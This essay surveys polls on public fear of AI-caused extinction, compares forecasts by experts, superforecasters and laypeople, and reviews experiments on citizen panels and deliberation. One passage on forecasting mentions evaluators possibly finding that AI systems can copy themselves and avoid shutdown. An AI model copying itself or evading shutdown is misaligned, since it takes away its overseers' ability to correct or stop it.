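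Kahan's theory of group loyalty fits this pattern better than availability does. By September the parties' leading figures had taken sides. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and President Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. In a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov later that month, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). This suggests that AI is becoming a marker of political identity in the United States.

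The question is ambiguous, because a person may be "very concerned" about extinction either because she thinks it likely or because it would be terrible. The answers also don't always follow logic. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and 41% of Americans were concerned. In 2023, about 70% had told YouGov they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so concern about technology in general should be at least as high. Perhaps few people think of weapons when they read "technology", or perhaps a specific danger is easier to picture.

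Polls that ask about likelihood differ even more. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (reported in SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and only 27% thought AI likely to make humanity extinct (reported in Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The results are 26 points apart, although both polls used the word "likely" and came before the July incidents. Differences between polls with different wording could therefore reflect the questions rather than a change in opinion.

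Some respondents to the Yahoo survey also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. While 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% called both outcomes likely. Both could be true, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but probably not all of these respondents had considered that.

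The most widely reported poll came from Public First, which questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make up the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But more than a third of that 63% chose "moderate risk", which could mean 2% to one person and 30% to another. The interviews also began the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, in a week of heavy news coverage of the subject. Public First asked the same question of over 2,000 people in each of five other countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France). Counting the US, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk, as Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть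 пригальмувати* (2026) reports, and an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain.

Two polls give no sign that familiarity with AI reduces concern about extinction, as it should if the concern comes from ignorance. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Early in 2026, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% overall. However, people who say they know a great deal about AI may not, and few people in the technology industry build advanced AI.

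### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the extinction debate often argue that it distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They used experiments, which can isolate the effect of headlines better than a series of polls. Across three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

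The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was much higher to begin with. Polls show a similar pattern. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned about extinction rose from 37% to 43%, and the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a survey from the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, when the news was full of apocalyptic warnings. Only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

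Judging by this result, members of a citizen panel who hear about extinction will probably not forget about jobs or deepfakes. But reading a few headlines, which contain very little evidence, raised participants' concern about catastrophe. This gives some support to the complaint that news coverage sways the public. The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read the headlines, so they cannot show whether the extra concern lasts. They also cannot show whether journalists and legislators, who have limited time, neglect one problem when they turn to another.

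### How bad would extinction be?

Two people can agree about the chance of extinction and still disagree about how much worse it would be than a disaster that humanity survives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

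*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the US across its studies. Participants were asked about three outcomes, namely no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They generally thought extinction was the worst outcome and wanted to prevent it. But only about a quarter of the British participants who saw the basic version of the question thought that going from 80% killed to everyone killed was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% killed.

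The majority's answer makes sense if only people now alive count. In a world of eight billion, 6.4 billion people die in the first step and another 1.6 billion in the second. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never exist has reason to give the minority's answer. Philosophers disagree about whether to count those generations, so neither answer is a factual mistake.

Small changes to the case affected many people's judgments. Close to half thought extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers drew people's attention to the long-term consequences, and it reached about three quarters when survival would have led to an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and do not think about what comes after.

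This differs from the change between 5% and 1 in 15 million, where both forms of the graduates' question had the same correct answer, so at least one of their replies had to be badly wrong. Schubert and colleagues changed what was at stake or pointed out something people had overlooked, and a person may reasonably reply differently to a different case. A panel discussing extinction would probably hear about future generations from at least one witness, so its verdict could differ from an opinion poll's for good reasons. Organisers can also influence the verdict, because a briefing that focuses on a splendid future will make extinction seem worse than one that focuses on the immediate deaths.

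### Support for precaution

People's support for caution about AI depends much less on wording than their numerical estimates do. YouGov (2026) found that between 31 March and 2 April 2026, before the summer's incidents, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 4% wanted less. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac, 2026). In a later Quinnipiac poll, taken after the incidents, more than 90% of Americans considered it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In Britain, the share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 64% by 2023, according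 to YouGov. The five American polls on the pace of AI mentioned earlier also fit this pattern.

These majorities existed before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have created them. They also do not look like panic, since 54% of Americans chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared" when asked in the spring of 2026 how they felt about advances in AI.

Much of this support probably has little to do with extinction. In the 2018 survey of 395 Americans, people who thought extinction more likely were only slightly more likely to want the government to prioritize preventing it (the correlations were below 0.2). In *The Argument*'s poll, 25% of voters thought AI likely to end humanity but did not rank it among their two most important issues. Some of these voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, or think that politicians can do nothing about it. Others may have said "likely"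 to express unease rather than a probability above one half. Distrust of AI companies is another reason to want regulation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% in a year.

Support falls when a question includes a more drastic measure and what people would give up for it. Politico asked people to choose between pausing the development of more powerful AI and continuing for the sake of large benefits. Among Americans, 48% favoured the pause and 31% wanted to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries. Among Americans who had voted for Trump, 44% favoured the pause and 40% wanted to continue, and nearly half thought that the US must not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. People who want more caution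 in general could choose either option.

The public's general preference for precaution and its ranking of dangers therefore deserve more weight than its numerical estimates of risk, which governments should not use to calculate expected deaths. Someone organising a panel would learn more by asking members to compare AI with other hazards, and to choose between policies that each have drawbacks, than by asking them to estimate the chance of extinction.

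## Forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters compared

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction, but many people who give such estimates have also made predictions that could be checked within a few years. If specialists' predictions were much more accurate than the public's, that would support leaving specialists to judge AI risk. The best data come from the 2022 tournament whose organisers also surveyed the 912 graduates.

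### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked for four months on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw another team's arguments. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They also predicted one another's answers, and the organisers could score these predictions even on questions that would not resolve for decades.

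The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts. If each group had thought the other equally well informed, both should have revised their forecasts substantially, perhaps to around 1%.

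They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their view when they run little risk of an embarrassing result, and a forecast about 2100 carries almost no such risk. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were. The extreme forecasts alone are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to arrive with much more capable systems would give low numbers for the next few years and high ones for later. The misjudgment of other participants' views is better evidence, because participants could have found out what the others thought.

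Who took part may also have affected the forecasts. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists who already worry about extinction are probably more willing to spend four months discussing it, so the experts' forecast of 3% may be higher than a random sample of specialists would give.

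### A second attempt to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

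This time the question covered extinction and any collapse that would last at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion did not account for all of the fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

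The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also had similar expectations of how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the groups gave similar chances of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics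 at 30%.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Most of the disagreement may therefore remain even after carefully chosen questions are answered.

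### How accurate the forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap like that between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

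This is the clearest evidence so far that laypeople judge such matters worse. Some of the gap may come from effort, since the public answered a survey while the tournament's participants had months to think, teammates to correct them and rewards for doing well. Effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Specialist training does not explain the superforecasters' accuracy either. Experts answering questions in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters, most of whom were laypeople on the hazards in question. The superforecasters did have practice, and they had been selected for their record of success. Lack of expertise therefore seems to be the wrong shortcoming to object to in laypeople, at least for forecasts a few years ahead.

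Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected when many errors are independent. The median still did not beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

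The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
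| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four of these results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single result, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by perhaps 3 to 1. Four independent results would have favoured the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

In climate technology, the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less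 accurate on climate technology. It is hard to see how anyone could have known in advance in which field the experts would be more accurate.

### Groups of laypeople against groups of superforecasters

The 1.82 figure compares individuals, but a citizen panel is a group. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, also put 200 of its questions to people, which allows a comparison of groups. It recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific, and each answered 20 questions in an hour. The 39 superforecasters also answered 20 questions each, but had nine days and could discuss their forecasts for roughly the second half of that time.

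The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the public's median forecasts scored 0.145 and the superforecasters' 0.111. The public's improvement over answering 50% every time was therefore about three quarters as large as the superforecasters'.

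That is a respectable result for an hour's work. Yet the public still did worse than the superforecasters, even though each question had an average of 49 answers from the public and only eight from superforecasters. This would be expected if laypeople share some of their errors.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a monthly survey about AI, which it plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's members, who are 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult.

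For the public sample, the researchers invited about 2,600 people from an online survey platform who had been highly engaged in earlier projects lasting several weeks. They then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because both groups were scarce in the sample. They weighted the answers so that the sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the respondents but 20% of the population, each member's answer counts about double.

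Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. People who keep forecasting for weeks are probably more careful than the average American, and may well be more like those who would join a citizen panel if invited. Even so, the typical public participant spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters.

The two surveys that bear most directly on AI risk are the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026.

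| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI will complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

These members of the public do not look alarmist. They thought a major disaster caused by AI was about half as likely as the experts did, and they expected slower progress, as they had on 71% of comparable forecasts in the panel's first three surveys. Careless answering does not seem to explain this, since Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public with good forecasting records in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those with poor records.

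At least one of the public's forecasts was out of date before the survey closed. Their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3 hours. On 8 May, the research organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours were not much higher than the public's.

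The public was also the least hopeful about AI's effects. This is consistent with expecting slow progress and few disasters, because a person can think AI will make life somewhat worse without killing anyone. 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 58.3% of experts. About two thirds of each group thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

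People who make the same forecasts can still disagree about whether an effect is positive, partly because their values differ. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Every group's median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 2.5% a year. But the experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

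### The largest disasters and the latest news

An event that kills 50 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The spring survey also asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This fits Amodei's point that the danger depends on how AI develops.

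The Forecasting Research Institute published only the experts' medians for that question in its highlights, so the evidence that the public is not alarmist comes from the smaller event. The 35% does limit what a consistent person could answer about the larger catastrophe, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 50 people. But that limit is well above the experts' median for the larger catastrophe by 2050, which was 5% even with rapid progress. A member of the public could therefore be much more worried than the experts about the worst outcomes and still give a lower answer than they did about the smaller event.

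Because the same people answer repeatedly, the panel can also show which groups change their views in response to events. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public.

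Laypeople changed their minds the least over nine months of constant news about AI, which counts against the view that headlines easily sway them. If the new evidence was good, they may have responded too little. However, the scale measures AI's importance, not its danger, and both spring surveys ended before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Asking the same people again about the 50-death event would be a better test, because it would show whether the attack changed the public's forecasts more than the experts'.

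### A question that measured the wrong thing

On one early question, the public seemed to expect rapid AI progress more than the experts did, by 26% to 23%. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported these answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

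Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure she will win the election. Likewise, someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most members will choose something else. They also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI handling roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. Anyone who expected less progress had no suitable answer.

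In November 2025 the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. There is no longer any clear sign that the public expected faster progress overall, because neither figure shows how likely the respondents thought rapid progress was. The confusion arose because the forecasting specialists who wrote the question misdescribed the answers.

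### How far the experts' advantage reaches

Nobody has tested experts' forecasts of extinction, but skill at short-run forecasting is still some evidence of skill at long-run forecasting. Governments have to take advice from someone, and people who weigh evidence well about next year probably weigh it somewhat better than others about 2100.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to prefer superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe to those of experts. It cites a study in which superforecasters did better than academics at estimating ranges for the effects of development programmes two to nine years ahead. It also cites the finding that people who gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting other participants' answers. The essay acknowledges that track-record evidence is scant, and it predates the 2025 scores,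 which put experts and superforecasters level.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to extinction risk so completely that the better forecaster is certain to be closer to the truth, and an 80% chance that it makes no difference. The better forecaster then has a 60% chance (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) of being closer than a layperson. That is a reason to prefer the forecaster's estimate if one must choose between them, but only a weak reason to exclude the layperson.

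The tournament provided little evidence that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run risks. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Skill may still matter, because 38 questions measure it only roughly and most of the people compared were good forecasters. But if accuracy helped people judge long-run risks better, one might expect the most accurate participants to tend to give higher or lower estimates than the rest, and they did not.

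Ordinary scoring also reveals almost nothing about how well people judge very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to a person's Brier score, while a forecast of one in a million adds practically nothing. Two people who always gave these forecasts would have average scores only 0.0001 apart, however many questions they answered, until one of the events occurred. Someone whose good record shows that she can tell a 10% chance from a 40% chance may therefore still be unable to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million.

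Deferring entirely to the better forecasters would still not produce a single estimate, because experts and superforecasters were equally accurate but disagreed by a factor of eight about the probability of extinction from AI. The graduates' estimate of 2%, given when they answered in percentages, falls between the two. The experts forecast AI progress better, but this does not show whose extinction estimate is right, because the two sides in the 2023 project already agreed about how capable AI would become.

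Some of the sceptics doubted that the gap mattered for policy. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". The invented example of a delayed technology supports this view, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 300 times the 1 in 80,000 risk above which delay was the better policy. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure could still oppose the delay because she is unwilling to base large decisions on small probabilities. A better forecasting record would not entitle anyone to overrule her on that.

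## Experiments on what information and discussion change

Most of the laypeople in these surveys answered without a briefing or discussion. Members of a citizen panel would have both, so surveys may be a poor guide to the views a panel would reach. Discussion may not help, since the tournament's forecasters argued for four months and did not converge. But many of those forecasters, unlike most citizens, began with firm views and a good deal of knowledge.

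### What each design can establish

Researchers cannot separate a panel's effect from that of the news by surveying only its members before and after it meets, so they often add a comparison group. If support for slowing AI development rises from 40% to 55% among panel members, and from 40% to 50% among similar people who did not take part, the panel probably accounts for about 5 of the 15 points.

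People who agree to attend a discussion differ from those who refuse, so it is hard to find similar people to compare them with. Researchers can solve this by assigning people at random, either drawing lots among volunteers to decide who attends, or having everyone attend and drawing lots to decide which kind of discussion each person joins. *Experimental methods* explains that the aim is to vary one thing while holding everything else constant. An experiment that compares two kinds of discussion can show which works better, but not whether either is better than no discussion.

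Policy questions usually have no agreed correct answer, so researchers cannot tell from a change of opinion whether people moved towards the truth. They therefore add factual questions to their surveys, and a rise in correct answers is the most direct evidence that people learned something.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll. At the first one, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that participants learned facts about crime and changed many of their views. For example, the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

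America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together in Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss five national issues, while a comparison group answered the same questions at home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage also fell. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by the same researchers, reported that participants still voted differently from the comparison group about a year later.

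Moving closer together is good for a divided country, but it is not the same as becoming more accurate.

It is also unclear why people change their minds at these events. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, cite research on deliberative polls that found no robust predictor of who would change, not even how much people learned. They also cite evidence that people who know the least at the start change the most.

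### The Finnish experiment on nuclear power

In November 2006, political scientists in south-west Finland brought 135 people together for a day to decide whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. This experiment is unusually relevant because the hazard was technical, contested and potentially catastrophic, and because the researchers randomly assigned each group a method for reaching its decision.

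For the experiment reported in *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*, Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2008) wrote to a random sample of 2,500 voters. Of these, 592 returned a questionnaire and 244, fewer than one in ten of the sample, agreed to take part. The researchers invited 194 of the volunteers, balanced by age and sex, and 135 came, each receiving a gift voucher worth €100. The volunteers were more interested in politics and trusted parliament more than the others who returned the questionnaire. Among those who attended, 17% had at least a master's degree, compared with 7% of Finns.

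The day began with a quiz of ten questions about energy and five about politics in general. Participants then read a briefing and spent two hours hearing and questioning four speakers. A conservative member of parliament and the communications director of a nuclear power company spoke for nuclear energy, and a Green member of parliament and a representative of a conservation association spoke against it. Participants then held discussions for three hours in 12 moderated groups of 10 to 13 people.

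Six of the groups then decided by secret ballot. The other six had to write a common statement of the viewpoints and facts that their members accepted, though they did not have to agree about the power plant. Finally, everyone took the quiz again. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

| Quiz questions | How the group decided | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, answer in the briefing (6 questions) | Secret ballot | 2.88 | 3.99 | 1.11 |
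| | Common statement | 2.84 | 4.22 | 1.38 |
| Energy, answer not in the briefing (4 questions) | Secret ballot | 2.03 | 2.27 | 0.24 |
| | Common statement | 2.09 | 2.63 | 0.54 |
| General politics (5 questions) | Secret ballot | 2.88 | 2.93 | 0.05 |
| | Common statement | 2.79 | 2.76 | −0.03 |

Scores on the general politics questions, which serve as a rough control, did not rise, so practice at taking the quiz cannot explain the gains on energy. People learned most from the briefing, but they also picked up some facts that were not in it, either from the speakers or from one another. Grönlund and colleagues attribute the larger gain in the groups that wrote a statement to more thorough discussion, which is probably right, since all the groups heard the same speakers. But the advantage was only about a third of a question, and in 2008 they tested whether each kind of group had improved without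 testing whether one had improved more than the other.

*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) found no systematic difference between the two kinds of group in how members' opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. This eases the worry that members of an assembly agree only because they have to produce a joint text. But these participants spent only one day together, not several weekends.

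The quiz had questions about where Finland would store its nuclear waste and the year the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but none about how likely a serious accident was. Someone could have answered every question correctly and still been wrong about that probability by a factor of a thousand.

### Reading and talking

Every participant in the Finnish experiment both read and talked, so it could not fully separate the effects of reading and discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) tried to do so in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, using a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears witnesses and then agrees on a recommendation. They surveyed 12 jurors considering an environmental question in Far North Queensland, Australia, at the start, after the witnesses had finished, and at the end. The jurors' attitudes changed much more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion.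 Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", in which a person weighs the arguments privately and imagines what others would say.

One jury of twelve people is a weak basis for generalising, and the two phases did not fully separate reading from discussion. Thompson and colleagues point out that jurors questioned witnesses and chatted informally during the first phase, and knew that they would soon have to defend their views to the others. The first phase also lasted three times as long as the second. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that length cannot explain the changes, because they were not proportional to the time spent.

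Thompson and colleagues repeated the exercise with 47 people on three juries in Scotland, which considered how the country should decide about wind farms. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. The jurors heard witnesses on the first day and held their main discussion on the second. On a scale from −12 to 12, where higher numbers mean a better opinion of wind power, the juries' average answers were:

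| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | After the break | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm nearby) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (large wind farm nearby) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |

Across all 47 jurors, about four fifths of the total shift came on the first day. That supports Goodin and Niemeyer, although the Scottish jurors also heard the witnesses first. Members of Canadian citizens' assemblies that discussed the issue before and after hearing information also changed their views most in response to the information.

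In Ireland in 2011, by contrast, researchers gave a comparison group the same information packs as the members of a citizen panel but did not bring them together to discuss the subject. The comparison group changed its opinions less than the panel did. So written information alone is probably not a substitute for a panel, even if formal discussion is not the part that changes most minds. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to receive information, discussion, both or neither.

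The three Scottish juries also ended with very different views. They followed the same timetable and heard much the same evidence, though two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. The differences in view may be reasonable, since a proposed wind farm matters more to people who would live near it. But a government that convened only the Helensburgh jury would have concluded that informed Scots disliked wind power. For a national or global question such as the pace of AI, it would be safer to run several panels and see whether they agree.

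### When discussion makes things worse

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move a like-minded group further in the direction it already leaned. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated it in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about 60 people in two Colorado cities, mostly liberals in Boulder and mostly conservatives in Colorado Springs. Small groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and participants recorded their views privately before and after.

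The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. On the climate treaty, the Colorado Springs groups moved from near the middle of the scale to clear opposition. Members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they may also want the others' approval. A panel of people who were already worried about AI would probably leave more worried, whatever the facts. Engineers who all thought the danger was small could just as easily reassure one another.

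Evidence from mock juries is closer to the problem of small probabilities. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, that decided how much a company should pay as punishment for harming someone. Each juror privately wrote down a figure before the discussion. The jury's award was typically higher than the median of its members' figures, and in 27% of juries it was at least as high as the highest one. Discussion also made the awards less predictable.

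The researchers think people find it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. Jurors also rated how severe the punishment should be on a short scale with fixed ends, where discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Discussion caused a steady upward shift only in dollar awards, which had no upper limit and no familiar reference points.

As with the dollar amounts, a person who puts the odds of a catastrophe at "1 in X" can choose any X, and most people have little feeling for the difference between a million and a billion. Arguing for a higher chance of extinction may also be easier than arguing for a lower one, because people don't want to seem careless about everyone's lives. This is a guess, and embarrassment about sounding alarmist could have the opposite effect. But it would be unwise to assume that discussion alone will correct a group's wild estimates.

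### Mixed groups, rules and a moderator

Defenders of citizen panels reply that the Colorado groups lacked the mix of opinions, balanced information and moderator that panels normally have. They have good evidence. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined how each small group's views on each issue changed in 21 deliberative polls, a total of 2,601 cases. They found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme. If anything, groups became very slightly more moderate.

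Other experiments have tested parts of deliberation separately. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, had 207 Finns discuss immigration in either mixed or like-minded groups, all with a moderator and discussion rules. Even in like-minded groups, people who opposed immigration became somewhat more tolerant. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) then varied the rules. Like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a moderator and rules about justifying their views and respecting others'.

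Gastil (2018) reviewed dozens of studies in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* and concluded that deliberation can improve people's understanding and judgment, but only if the organisers deal with problems such as badly handled conflict and too little diversity for real disagreement.

However, mixing Democrats with Republicans may not be enough for tail risks. If members of both parties round a tiny probability up to 1%, nobody on the panel will be able to point out the error, so the correction has to come from a briefing.

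Landemore and Mercier's *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* defends discussion against critics who think that private reflection does more. It starts from the theory that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. On this theory, someone who thinks alone, or among friends who agree with her, mostly collects reasons for what she already believes, and she needs an opponent to expose the weak ones.

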